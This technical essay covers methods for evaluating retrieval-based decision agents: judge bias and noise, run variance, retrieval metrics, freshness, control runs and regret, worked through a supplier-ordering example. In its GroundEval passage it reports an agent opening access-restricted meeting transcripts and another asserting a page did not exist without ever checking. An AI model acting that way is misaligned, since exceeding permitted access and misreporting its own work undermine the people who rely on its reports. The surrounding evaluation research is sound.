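GLM 5.2 gave 2.6 points more than the scripts for work in MySQL and 16.3 more for work in HiveSQL. Because the excess varied with the database software, it may not cancel out when agents are compared. An agent that did badly in HiveSQL would lose fewer points than it should, and might rank above one whose mistakes were in MySQL.

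Meng and colleagues describe the higher scores as inflation because they treat their own scripts' scores as the truth. They required each script to give full marks to the original production code and less than full marks to a version that experts had deliberately broken. This shows that a script can distinguish a correct solution from at least one wrong one, but not that 74.3 is the right score for partly correct work. In most tasks, 30% of the score depends on the agent's working process, such as whether it explored the data enough, and human reviewers might reasonably score that differently.

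The model judges made some indisputable errors, such as awarding more than 13 points on a criterion worth at most 5. A line of code that capped the score would have prevented this. The models also graded from text alone, whereas the scripts could check the results in a database, so part of the difference may come from the evidence each grader had.

More cases would not have removed a steady bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated how precisely different designs measure the systems under test, treating the choice of judge as one source of error. On three of four benchmarks, two judges from a panel of nine did better with 30 items than one judge did with any number. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 items to match them. The six newest judges agreed more closely, and with enough items a single judge from that group reached the study's reliability threshold on three of the four benchmarks.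 A simulated judge is also a single judge, so if its penalty for defects is wrong, a test with 10,000 orders will give a very precise mean under the wrong penalty.

Standard reliability statistics don't reveal this either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a model judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each the same score both times. Its reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would be for any deterministic rule, regardless of the quality of the scores.

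### The agent's own variation

With a deterministic grader, any difference between runs must come from the agent or its surroundings. *AgentRewind* shows how large such differences can be. Timing can affect only one of its 82 graders, which waits for a local service to start. The agents' models ran at temperature 0. The main experiment combined 82 tasks, four error-handling strategies and two models, and ran each of the 656 combinations three times from the beginning.

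The three runs all succeeded or all failed in 490 combinations of task, model and strategy, or 74.7%. In the other 166, the agent succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Agreement ranged from 90.2% in one configuration to 48.8% in another, where a second model reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. The researchers suggest that the reviewer added variation, which is plausible because the grading code was the same throughout.

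Variation between runs can change a study's conclusions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that an agent's success rate could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run the researcher used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be only noise.

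In *DataClawEval*, the same scripts graded three runs of the model Hy3 on each task. Hy3's mean score was 70.5 using its best run on each task and 43.7 using its worst. It passed 76% of the tasks at least once but only 49% all three times.

Two other studies tried to measure the sources of variation separately. *AgentLens* (2026), which assesses coding agents, ran one configuration five times and attributed 60.5% of the variance in the overall score to formal checks of whether the agent had completed the task. Half of its 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, found that the sources contributed more evenly. Repeating everything three times gave a standard deviation in the success rate of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Repeating only the grading, on the same runs, gave 0.95 and 0.79.

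The Kimi figures can't both be accurate for the same set-up, because repeating everything includes repeating the grading and should produce at least as much variation as repeating the grading alone. Three repeats are too few for a precise estimate, but the figures suggest that judge noise isn't always negligible. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) also repeated the grading three times, on 100 recorded phone tasks. The verdict changed on six tasks with GPT-5-mini as the judge and on four with Gemini 3 Flash.

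In the supplier test, variation could begin with the query. In one run the agent's model searches for "delivery deadline policy" and finds the 10-day limit, and the simulated judge picks B. In the next run it searches for "rules on late parts" and misses the policy, and a judge that assumes a cautious 7-day deadline then picks A. The code worked correctly both times, but the hard cut-off increased the effect of this variation, because a small change in the search led to a different order rather than just a slightly different score.

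*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further sources of variation outside the model, including retry policies, timeouts and changes in external services. A search that times out can leave the judge without a policy, just as a bad query can.

A researcher can also remove the agent's live model by generating every query from a fixed template and searching a fixed index with a deterministic method. One run per case is then enough, but the test covers a fixed pipeline rather than an agent's own decisions about searching.

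### Replaying a real model's answers

Another way to make a judge repeatable is to save a real model's answers and reuse them. *CALM* (Cheng, 2026) did this in a simulation of how people travel around New York City. A language model planned each traveller's activities, and ordinary code then checked that the plan was feasible, chose a means of transport and updated the traffic. The program saved each response under a hash of its prompt, a code computed from the text that changes if the text does. In a replay, the program computes the hash, looks up the saved response and runs the later steps again. Cheng replayed 900 traveller-days from 614 stored prompt-response pairs without any new calls to the model.

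In the supplier test, this method would preserve a real model's ratings, including the influence of considerations that no one had thought to put into a formula. It would work well for experiments on the steps after the judge, because a researcher could change the tie-break or the selector and reuse the same ratings every time.

Looking up stored answers by a hash of the prompt would work badly for experiments on retrieval. The judge's prompt contains the retrieved records, so if a new retriever returns one extra document, or the same documents in a different order, the hash changes and the store has no matching answer. The same thing happens if the agent's designer corrects a typo in the instructions or the prompt includes today's date.

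The program then has to stop or call the live model. If it calls the model, the experiment mixes old answers with new ones, which may come from a later version of the model. Returning the closest saved answer would be worse, because the judge would be rating records that the retriever hadn't returned. A simulated judge avoids this problem because it can compute a rating for any set of records whose fields it can read.

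A saved answer is also only one draw from the model. In the earlier example, the live evaluator put A ahead of B in 24% of runs. If the saved answer came from one of those runs, the replay will choose A every time. Saving 20 answers per prompt would preserve some of the variation but require 20 times as many model calls.

### What researchers publish

Studies often leave out the materials needed to repeat their experiments. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) checked 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on multi-stage systems, such as retrieval-augmented generation and agents. They searched the papers, appendices and linked code for the details needed to rerun each evaluation.

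| Material | Papers where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Randomness controls (seeds, number of runs or sampling method) | 75% |
| Records of intermediate steps | 61% |
| Prompts for the evaluation | 37% |
| Judge configuration | 27% |

Papers on retrieval-augmented generation fully specified the judge in 59% of cases and the document collection or index in 75%. For papers on agents, the figures were 42% and 18%. A study of a retrieval-augmented decision agent belongs to both groups and needs to report both sets of details.

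Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct 20 of the evaluations from the papers alone, without any linked code, and report success with two. That count may be too high, because they required a full specification of the model and the prompts, and their own breakdown lists no paper among the 20 that gave either in full. The most common obstacle was missing randomness controls, which blocked 80% of the reconstructions. Missing generation prompts and missing sampling settings each blocked 60%, and missing snapshots of the retrieval data blocked 40%.

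A simulated judge makes a test easier to repeat, because a few dozen lines of code replace the judge's prompt, model version and settings. Repeating the test still requires the agent's prompts and the retrieval data. Suppose a researcher publishes the supplier judge's code but not the policy store, and the company later changes the deadline from 10 days to 7. Anyone who reruns the test on the current store will see the agent choose A instead of the published B, and without the original records they can't tell whether the store, the retriever or the agent caused the difference.

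## Measuring retrieval: did the right information arrive?

Suppose the researcher did publish the original policy store, and a rerun of the test again ends with an order from B. B is the right supplier, but the order doesn't show that the retriever found the right policy. The store might also hold two expired versions, with deadlines of 14 and 7 days. If neither has an end date, the simulated judge can't identify them as expired and applies whichever deadline it receives.

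| Deadline received | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days (current) | 55 | 60 | 0 | B |
| 14 days (expired) | 55 | 60 | 50 | B |
| 7 days (expired) | 55 | 0 | 0 | A |

With the 14-day deadline, C counts as on time and its score rises from 0 to 50, but B still leads, so a test that logs only the order records a success despite the error. The 7-day deadline rules B out, so the company orders from A and the mistake shows in the order.

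With these three offers, 11 of the 19 wrong whole-number deadlines between 1 and 20 days still produce the right order, so those errors go unnoticed. Any deadline of 9 days or more leads to B, and 6 to 8 days leads to A. With anything shorter, all three suppliers score 0 and the tie-break picks C.

The same retrieval error that did no harm on one order can do harm on the next. If C cut its defect rate to 2%, it would score 65 under the 14-day deadline, and the company would buy parts that arrive two days late. Because the offers determine whether the error changes the purchase, a researcher measuring a retriever's quality has to compare the records it returned with the records it should have returned.

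### Hits, recall and precision

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the retriever returns the record with the right parameters. Researchers usually count only the first few results, so hit@3 is the share of cases with the right record among the top three. When a case needs several records, recall and precision are more informative. Recall here is the share of the needed records that the retriever returned, and precision is the share of the returned records that were needed.

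*AuditKIT* (2026) compared two keyword-based retrievers, BM25 and TF-IDF, on six questions. Each question had ten paragraphs, two of which contained the supporting facts, and each retriever returned three. Both had a hit@3 of 0.833, meaning they found at least one supporting paragraph for five of the six questions. Recall, however, was 0.750 for BM25 and 0.583 for TF-IDF, which works out to nine and seven of the twelve supporting paragraphs. A difference of two paragraphs is far too small to rank the retrievers, but a hit rate would not show this kind of difference in a large test either.

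A simulated judge computes its ratings from values, so it makes sense to count values as well as records:

- Parameter recall is the share of the parameters needed by the scoring rule for which the judge received the correct value.
- Parameter precision is the share of correct values among all the values that the judge received for those parameters.

Suppose the rule needs a deadline, a spending limit and a maximum defect rate from the store. The retriever returns the current deadline, both expired deadlines and the current spending limit. Parameter recall is 2/3, because the maximum defect rate is missing, and parameter precision is 2/4.

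Counting records and counting values can give different results for the same search. Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into chunks, and a chunk with the policy's title may count as a hit even though it lacks the deadline clause the judge needs. An email that quotes the 10-day deadline may count as a miss because it isn't the official record. It also helps to count values both in the retrieved text and after parsing. If the text contained the deadline but the judge never received it, the parser is at fault.

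A system can achieve high recall by returning many records. Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, scored 13 memory systems on the records they returned, before any model wrote an answer. The store held only 35 main records. A plain similarity search had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.09, and the commercial system Mem0 had 0.99 and 0.06. For a query about a login service's dependencies, Mem0 returned 18 records, including one of the two that the query called for. Flynt's own system scored 1.00 on both measures, but Flynt also wrote the lists of acceptable records for each query, so the ranking deserves some caution.

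Some surplus records affect a simulated judge much more than others. Seventeen records about office furniture would have no effect, since none contains a deadline, but a single expired purchasing policy could change the order. A retriever with low record precision may therefore still have high parameter precision.

A store can also be too small for comparing retrievers. Orbit AI, the workplace assistant that Gupta and colleagues graded with keyword rules, searched three documents of 108 to 120 words. The software splits documents every 1,000 words, so each document was a single chunk, and it always supplied the top two. Picking two of the three at random would include any given document two times in three. For a question that depends on one document, a perfect retriever would beat that by only 33 percentage points, and two competent retrievers would probably tie. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge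 that their benchmark provides limited evidence about retrieval from larger collections. The gain from adding task records and chat messages came from access to more sources, so it doesn't show that the document search ranks well.

### Freshness

Retrieving an expired policy is a common error because expired policies closely resemble current ones. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often retrieval returns outdated information, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store received each version of a fact in order, and each query asked for the current one. A top result counted as current if it gave the present value, stale if it gave an outdated value of the right fact, and a miss if it concerned another fact.

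On the 468 facts reserved for testing, a similarity search over the whole store returned a current record first for 46.4% of queries and a stale one first for 53.0%, and missed the fact for 0.6%. Counting any record about the right fact as a hit would have given a hit rate of 99.4%.

The lower-ranked results matter too. Murshed compared a store that kept all old versions of records with one that overwrote them. Both put the same record first for all 468 queries, and that record was current in 98.9% of cases. The top five results contained both a current and a stale version for 99.8% of queries in the first store and for none in the second, a measure Murshed calls contamination@5. Qwen2.5 14B, answering from those five results, was right 32.7% of the time with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68.4% and 97.9%.

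Adding the year to each record almost removed the problem, and Qwen then scored 98.3% with both stores. This fix depends on reliable dates. Contamination also has to be reported together with the share of current results, because a retriever can lower contamination by failing to return the current version.

These accuracy figures come from live models. A simulated judge that takes the first deadline it finds and ignores the rest would give the same ratings with either store, while one that waits for confirmation whenever records conflict would stop on nearly every query in the contaminated store. Researchers who want to apply the results to a live model therefore need to measure contamination even if it doesn't affect the simulated judge's fixed rule.

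Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, measured freshness by checking an agent's answers. They simulated a company's software licences and recorded every change in a ledger, from which they could compute the right answer for any date. An answer is a freshness error if it is wrong now but was right when the system last refreshed the data behind it. An agent answered 180 questions from stored copies of the data that were 28 days old. It made 4 freshness errors with scheduled refreshing and 45 with refreshing turned off.

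By this definition, a stale value counts as a freshness error only if it changes the answer. The 7-day deadline causes a freshness error because it leads to A, which was the right choice when that deadline applied but isn't now. The 14-day deadline doesn't cause one, because it leads to B, which is the correct choice today. Counting freshness errors therefore undercounts stale retrievals.

The age of the data has the opposite fault, because old data can still be correct. A three-year-old policy, for example, may still be in force. In the 28-day test, the copies of contract terms were 29 days old whether refreshing was on or off, but they caused no freshness errors because contracts rarely changed. For each returned record, it is most useful to log the version and whether that version applied on the day of the order. Singh and colleagues also recommend recording when each kind of data was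 last refreshed. Their count of expired copies was zero in both settings, because the system renewed everything in time with refreshing on and never ran the expiry check with it off.

### Control runs

To measure how much the retriever contributes to the agent's choices, a researcher can keep the agent, judge and selector fixed and replace the retriever's results with a known input. A hit rate of 85% doesn't measure that contribution.

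- **Correct record supplied.** The judge receives the current policy directly. Any wrong choice that remains must come from the parser, the scoring rule or the selector.
- **No record.** The judge receives nothing and uses its fallback. This shows how often the agent would succeed without retrieval.
- **Shuffled record.** The judge receives a policy that belongs to a different order. It has the right format and length but the wrong content, so this run shows how often any policy at all would have done.

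In the supplier example, the correct record leads to B. With no record, the result is B if the fallback is "no deadline" and A if it is a cautious 7 days. A shuffled record leads to B if its deadline is 14 days and to A if it is 7 days. Under the "no deadline" fallback, a working retriever and one that is switched off give the same result on this order. A test made up largely of such orders would make every retriever look good. With a fixed judge, the controls take almost no compute, so a researcher can run them before the main experiment and add orders in which the deadline changes the choice.

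There are two ways to supply the correct record, and *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark in which agents select articles for meta-analyses, uses both. One version places the right articles ahead of the ordinary search results, and the other supplies only the right articles. If an agent does well only with the second, the extra articles are distracting it. A supplier judge that always uses the first deadline it is given would do equally well with both, so its scores would not show that extra records are harmless to other agents.

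Shuffling also needs care. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long real-world conversations, shuffles the answer key and leaves the retrieved messages unchanged. For each question, it takes another question from the same person, measures how far back that question's relevant messages lie, and marks the messages at the same distances from the current question as correct. These substitutes are about as recent as the real answers but unrelated to the question, so a retriever that scores well against them is probably exploiting recency instead of content. A further check gives every method 20 messages known to be wrong, and any score above zero means there is a bug.

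For the supplier test, the equivalent is to swap policies between orders of the same kind and year. If a laboratory's glassware order received the policy for office cleaning, the parser might find no deadline, and the shuffled run would become a second no-record run.

In the no-record run, a live model may still know some answers from its training. Murshed's two models answered 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions without any records. A simulated judge has no background knowledge, so its result in that run depends on the fallback and the offers.

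Sometimes a search should return nothing. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tested retrieval for coding agents and included 50 real problem reports whose cause lay outside the code being searched, for example in another company's service. It also paired 32 reports with the wrong code base. Letting a retriever return nothing when its confidence was low seemed to help across the two groups combined, but it did not help on the 50 realistic cases alone. The supplier test could include orders for which no policy sets a deadline, because without them, always returning something would not lower a retriever's score.

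Researchers disagree about how well retrieval scores predict output quality. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that measures based on individual facts reliably predicted the quality of generated answers, though the link could weaken in complex or iterative systems. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) found that retrieval scores did not robustly predict answer quality on unseen topics. An agent that decides when to search again is an iterative system, so it seems safer to assume a weaker link. With a fixed judge, the link is exact because anyone can compute which choice follows from which deadline, but it holds only for that judge's scoring rule.

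### Checking how the agent reached its decision

An agent may search several times, and the final answer often doesn't show which search went wrong. In one of Gupta and colleagues' runs, the small model Llama 3.2 called the task tool and then reported that the document-export task did not exist, although it was in the database. The tool may have returned nothing useful, or the model may have overlooked the entry. To tell which happened, an evaluator needs the evidence path, which is the recorded sequence of searches, fetched records and citations that led to the decision.

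*GroundEval*, also by Flynt, scores evidence paths with fixed rules. Each task has a contract, a machine-readable statement of what the agent must check, which evidence it may use, the latest date allowed for that evidence, and the expected answer. Software drafts the contract from an ordinary run of the agent, and a person corrects the draft before scoring. A contract for the supplier agent could require it to fetch the policy in force on the day of the order. An agent that used the 14-day deadline would then fail the check even though it chose B.

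*GroundEval* divides its questions into three tracks. Each run gets an answer score and a trajectory score, which measures the evidence path.

| Track | What the agent must do | Questions | Answer weight | Trajectory weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Decide whether a person could have known something by a certain date | 30 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual | Identify whether one event caused another | 27 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
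| Silence | Search the expected places before reporting that something doesn't exist | 39 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The weighted sum is then multiplied by a penalty for breaking the rules on access and dates:

final score = (answer weight × answer score + trajectory weight × trajectory score) × (1 − *v*)²

Here *v* is the violation rate over the agent's tool calls. A rate of 25% leaves 56% of the score, and a rate of 50% leaves 25%.

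Flynt tested the method on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people, nine software systems and 22,530 events over 60 days. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered every question twice, once with search tools and once without access to the company's records.

Flynt emphasises an example from the Silence track, in which the agent had to say whether a page had been created in the company's documentation system on a certain day. The agent replied that it had not, and described a plausible search. The page existed, but the agent had never fetched it. Flynt had two language models judge the reply. Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85, while *GroundEval* gave it an answer score of 0.

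This is weaker evidence for checking evidence paths than it first appears. The two judges received only the question and the reply, without the record of the run or the correct answer, so they could not discover that the page existed. The 0 came from comparing the agent's "false" with the "true" in the answer key, which any program with the key could have done. The part of the score that depended on the evidence path was 0.273, and the combined score was 0.191. A fairer comparison would give the judges the same record and contract that the program used. They might still do badly, since the judge in Im's airline and retail study had the policy document and missed almost all of the forbidden changes.

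The run without tools is a no-record control, and its results are awkward for the benchmark.

| Track | Answer score with tools | Answer score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| Counterfactual | 0.063 | 0.220 |
| Silence | 0.359 | 0.487 |

The agent scored lower with tools on two of the three tracks. Its average score, weighted by the number of questions, was about 0.23 with tools and 0.32 without. One possible reason is that a poor search lowers the score more than guessing does. An agent that looks in the wrong place and finds nothing will confidently report that the page doesn't exist, whereas guessing yes or no is right about half the time. Flynt suggests that a small gap between the two conditions may mean that the wording of the questions gives the answers away, but doesn't explain why the agent did worse with tools. The cause remains unclear because only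 one model was tested. Answer scores on these questions would be a poor way to rank retrievers, since a retriever that returned nothing might score highest.

The penalty is also missing from one final score. A Perspective question asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. The discussion was in the meeting transcripts, which are closed to her department. The agent opened transcripts anyway, committed seven violations and gave the wrong answer. Its answer score was 0, its trajectory score was 0.384 and its final score was 0.230, which is 0.6 × 0.384 with no penalty applied. If half of the agent's tool calls had been violations, the final score should have been about 0.06.

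The penalty does appear in the averages. The Perspective track has a combined score of 0.468 before the penalty, a violation rate of 0.124 and a final score of 0.359, which is what the formula gives when applied to the track as a whole. Perhaps Flynt's software applied the penalty only to the track average. The violations may also have lowered Patty's trajectory score directly, as Flynt's account implies. Where the penalty is applied matters to anyone who wants to reject unsafe runs, because a run in which the agent opened everything it shouldn't have barely lowers an average that includes many clean runs.

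The basic idea of checking the path still holds, but the check can cover only what the software records. If the supplier agent's designer had pasted the 10-day deadline into its instructions, the agent would have the right value without fetching anything, but it would fail a contract that required it to fetch the policy.

### Deciding which records count as relevant

Every measure described so far requires a list of the right records. In an invented store, whoever wrote the test knows which policy is current. In a company's real store of 100,000 documents, someone has to read and label them. Using a live model to do this brings back the cost and variability that a simulated judge was meant to remove.

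In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could instead write a program for each search topic, which would then label any number of documents without further model calls. The programs, called ExecJudges, grade documents for relevance to a query, whereas the supplier judge rates options.

For each topic, Claude Opus 5.5 receives the query, the official grading guidelines, a few graded examples from other topics and five ungraded passages from the same topic, then independently writes three programs. For web-search topics, each program runs four yes-or-no checks on a passage: whether it is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns the results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final label is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down.

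One topic is the question of when the Salvation Army was founded. All three programs gave a grade of 3 to a passage that names 1865 and the founder. A passage about the organisation's command structure in 1878 got grades of 1, 0 and 1, which average to less than 1 and were rounded down to 0. Human assessors also gave the first passage a 3 and the second a 0.

The researchers used seven collections from TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations in which assessors at the US standards agency NIST grade documents by hand. The table shows agreement with those assessors as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. "DL" stands for the yearly Deep Learning track, which uses web-search queries. In the last two columns, the program writer and the Sonnet judge also received 16 human grades for each topic.

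| Collection | Programs | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 grades | Sonnet 5.5, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID (medical) | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

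Without human grades for the topic, the programs roughly matched Sonnet on the first four collections and did worse on the other three. The researchers developed the method on the 2019 and 2020 collections and changed it after a pilot on 2021, so the later collections are the better guide. When Sonnet graded one passage at a time, it significantly outperformed the programs on DL 2022, Robust04 and TREC-COVID.

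Sixteen human grades per topic improved the programs a great deal and put them ahead of Sonnet on the first four collections. But the researchers needed existing grades to pick 16 passages that covered every grade. When they instead used the top three passages from a keyword search, as an assessor starting from scratch might, the grades hardly changed agreement. The method also depends on a strong model to write the programs. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B replaced Opus, agreement without topic grades dropped to between 0.344 and 0.486 on the first three collections.

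The programs depend mostly on lists of words and phrases, which explains some of their mistakes. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage tells readers to think of anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge that heat and cold will travel across. Human assessors and Sonnet gave it a 2. Every program searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", found none and gave it a 0. The 16 human grades didn't help with this passage. A program that labels purchasing policies by looking for the word "deadline" would miss "maximum lead time" in the same way.

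Imperfect labels can still rank retrievers correctly, because errors that affect all retrievers equally leave their order unchanged. Agichtein and colleagues therefore ranked the search systems entered in the DL 2019 to 2022 evaluations, once with the human grades and once with the programs' grades. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was between 0.87 and 0.91 for the programs without topic grades and between 0.93 and 0.94 for the programs with 16 topic grades. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.87 means that the two rankings order 6.5% of system pairs differently.

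Most of those pairs are easy, since a good system and a bad one are hard to confuse. Among the ten best systems of 2022, tau fell to 0.244 without topic grades, which corresponds to 17 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. With 16 grades it was 0.689, or 7 pairs. Someone choosing a retriever for an agent is usually comparing strong candidates, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. (Publishing the programs could also let a retriever's builders tune it to their word lists.)

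For comparison, the researchers also tried a much cruder labelling method, which ranked the passages by BM25, the keyword formula, and gave the highest grades to those at the top. The resulting system rankings had a tau of −0.559 for 2019, −0.174 for 2020 and 0.171 for 2021. The 2019 and 2020 rankings were therefore closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the ranking itself. This happened because the labels gave most credit to passages a keyword retriever would return, which raised systems that worked like BM25 and lowered those that found good passages with different wording.

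Another simple method based its labels on the similarity of meaning between query and passage. These labels agreed poorly with the assessors' grades for individual passages (alpha of 0.378 for 2019 and 0.250 for 2020), but they still ranked the systems well (tau of 0.867 and 0.856). Agreement on labels and agreement on rankings therefore need separate checks.

A researcher could easily repeat the keyword mistake in the supplier test by searching the policy store for "delivery deadline" and marking the top results as the correct records. A keyword retriever would then have an excellent hit rate, and a retriever that found the policy with the "maximum lead time" clause would lose points for it.

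## Measuring selection: did the agent choose well with what it had?

Suppose the retriever returns the current policy with its 10-day deadline, and the company still orders from A. Every retrieval measure will look perfect, because the error happened at a later stage. Finding it requires scoring the choice itself.

Selection accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent picks the reference choice (the option that counts as correct). It depends on retrieval as well as selection, because an agent can't reliably respect a deadline it never received.

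### One score, three quantities

Let *h* be the hit rate, *a* the agent's accuracy when the right parameters arrive, and *b* its accuracy when they don't. Out of *n* cases, the right parameters arrive in *hn*, and the agent chooses correctly in *a* × *hn* of those. They fail to arrive in (1 − *h*)*n*, and the agent chooses correctly in *b* × (1 − *h*)*n*. Adding the correct choices and dividing by *n* gives

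selection accuracy = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

*b* is often well above 0, since the wrong information can lead to the right supplier, as the expired 14-day deadline did. These two invented agents have the same overall score:

| | *h* | *a* | *b* | Selection accuracy | Accuracy if *h* were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 75% | 80% |
| Agent 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 75% | 95% |

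A perfect retriever would add 5 points for Agent 1 and 20 for Agent 2. The score of 75% can't distinguish them because it gives one equation with three unknowns, and measuring the hit rate *h* still leaves two. Each extra point of hit rate adds *a* − *b* points of accuracy, so if *a* and *b* are equal, better retrieval doesn't improve accuracy.

Similar pairs occur in real data. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro et al., 2026) tested question-answering systems on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. With the same retriever, the small models Apertus 8B and Qwen3.5 9B both answered 26.0% correctly. If a refusal to answer counts as a failure, the study's estimates imply an *a* of about 0.49 and a *b* of about 0.22 for Apertus, and about 0.61 and 0.20 for Qwen. Qwen made better use of complete evidence, but the retriever found both paragraphs for only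 15.1% of the questions.

The two models also failed differently. Qwen declined to answer 48.9% of the questions and got about 25% wrong, while Apertus declined 3.8% and got about 70% wrong. A purchasing agent that stops and asks for help causes less trouble than one that orders from the wrong supplier, so a test should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

When a case needs several records, *h* should count only the cases in which the agent receives all of them. An agent that has the deadline but not the spending limit counts as a miss, though it may do better than an agent that has neither. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity search returns at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it returns every passage a question needs.

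### Estimating *a* and *b*

The quickest method is to sort the cases from an ordinary run into hits and misses and compute each group's accuracy. This gives the exact *a* and *b* for that run, but the cases in the two groups may differ in difficulty.

Suppose a test has 60 simple orders and 40 complicated ones, and the retriever finds the right policy for 50 of the simple orders and 20 of the complicated ones. With the right policy, the agent chooses correctly on every simple order and on half of the complicated ones. Its accuracy on the orders where the retriever found the right policy is 60 out of 70, or 86%. If the researcher instead gives the agent the right policy for all 100 orders, its accuracy is 80%.

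The 86% measures how well the agent used the policies its own retriever found, and the 80% estimates its accuracy with a perfect retriever. If the agent gets 30% of the misses right, its actual selection accuracy is 69%, but setting *a* to 80% in the formula gives 65%.

Estimating *b* takes more care because retrieval can fail in many ways, and a control run with no record covers only one of them. Collecting the wrong records that the retriever returns and giving them to the agent in the same proportions produces a better estimate.

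Supplying the right records can greatly change the result. On the search benchmark *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of questions correctly when it searched with BM25, and 93.49% when given all the documents labelled as relevant. The overall score can't be lower than *h* × *a*, where *h* is the share of questions for which the model's search found what it needed and *a* is its accuracy on those questions. If *a* were also 93.49%, *h* could be at most 16%. The real *a* is probably lower, since search results mix relevant documents with irrelevant ones, so *h* could be higher.

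The same test shows that supplying more of the right material can cause errors. Qwen3-32B scored 83.25% with the documents supplied, and 50 of its errors occurred because the documents exceeded the model's input limit. A retriever that returned only the key passages would have avoided those errors.

A comparison between supplied and retrieved records is easiest to interpret when nothing else changes. In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues gave models all the relevant news articles plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search 609 articles. The researchers warn that this isn't a direct comparison because the two sets of candidate articles differ.

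The run with no record also shows whether retrieval helps. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) points out that imperfect retrieval can lower accuracy when a model is likely to answer correctly from its own knowledge. For example, an agent with *h* at 0.7, *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.4 is right 75% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time without searching, retrieval lowers its accuracy by five percentage points.

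### Regret: how much a wrong choice costs

Selection accuracy counts an order from A and an order from C as one error each. Regret is the true score of the best option minus the true score of the option chosen. With the 10-day deadline, the scores are 55 for A, 60 for B and 0 for C, so regret is 5 for choosing A and 60 for choosing C.

Accuracy and mean regret can rank two agents in opposite ways. Over 100 copies of this order, an agent that chooses A ten times and B otherwise has an accuracy of 90% and a mean regret of 0.5. An agent that chooses C twice and B otherwise has an accuracy of 98% and a mean regret of 1.2.

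The scores have to come from the true parameters, not from what the retriever returned. In the earlier case, C cuts its defect rate and wins under the expired 14-day deadline, so the regret is 0 by the agent's own ratings. Under the policy in force, C is late and scores 0, so the true regret is 60.

The selector did nothing wrong in that case. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) points out that regret computed from hidden facts mixes bad decisions with uncertainty that the agent couldn't avoid, so it compares its agent with a planner that has only the agent's information. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) uses a similar reference, which receives the same observations as the language model under test. The reference still has an advantage, because it knows the probabilities behind the simulation and the model gets only a description in words. A supplier test can report both 60 points of regret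 for the whole system and 0 for the selector given the records it had.

Regret is only as meaningful as the scores used to calculate it. C's regret of 60 depends on the convention that late offers score 0, but if a missing part stops a production line, the real loss could be far larger than any difference in price. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that doesn't require an estimate of that loss. A plan that breaks a hard constraint has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is how much worse it is than the best one, expressed as a proportion and never more than 1. On this scale, choosing A has a loss of 5/60, or about 0.08, and choosing C has a loss of 1.

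The study's 43 tasks involve plans such as delivery routes and staff rotas. The agent's records leave out some facts, which it can learn only by asking a simulated human operator, and an optimisation program scores the plan against the complete facts. Four models' first plans broke a hard constraint on 58% to 98% of the tasks when the models had to ask for missing facts, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact at the start. The best model's loss rose from 0.03 with the facts supplied to 0.60 without them, so most of its loss came from missing information rather than an inability to plan.

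Regret can also show whether a missing fact is worth looking up. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the deadline is 7 or 10 days.

| Choice | Regret if 10 days | Regret if 7 days | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 60 |

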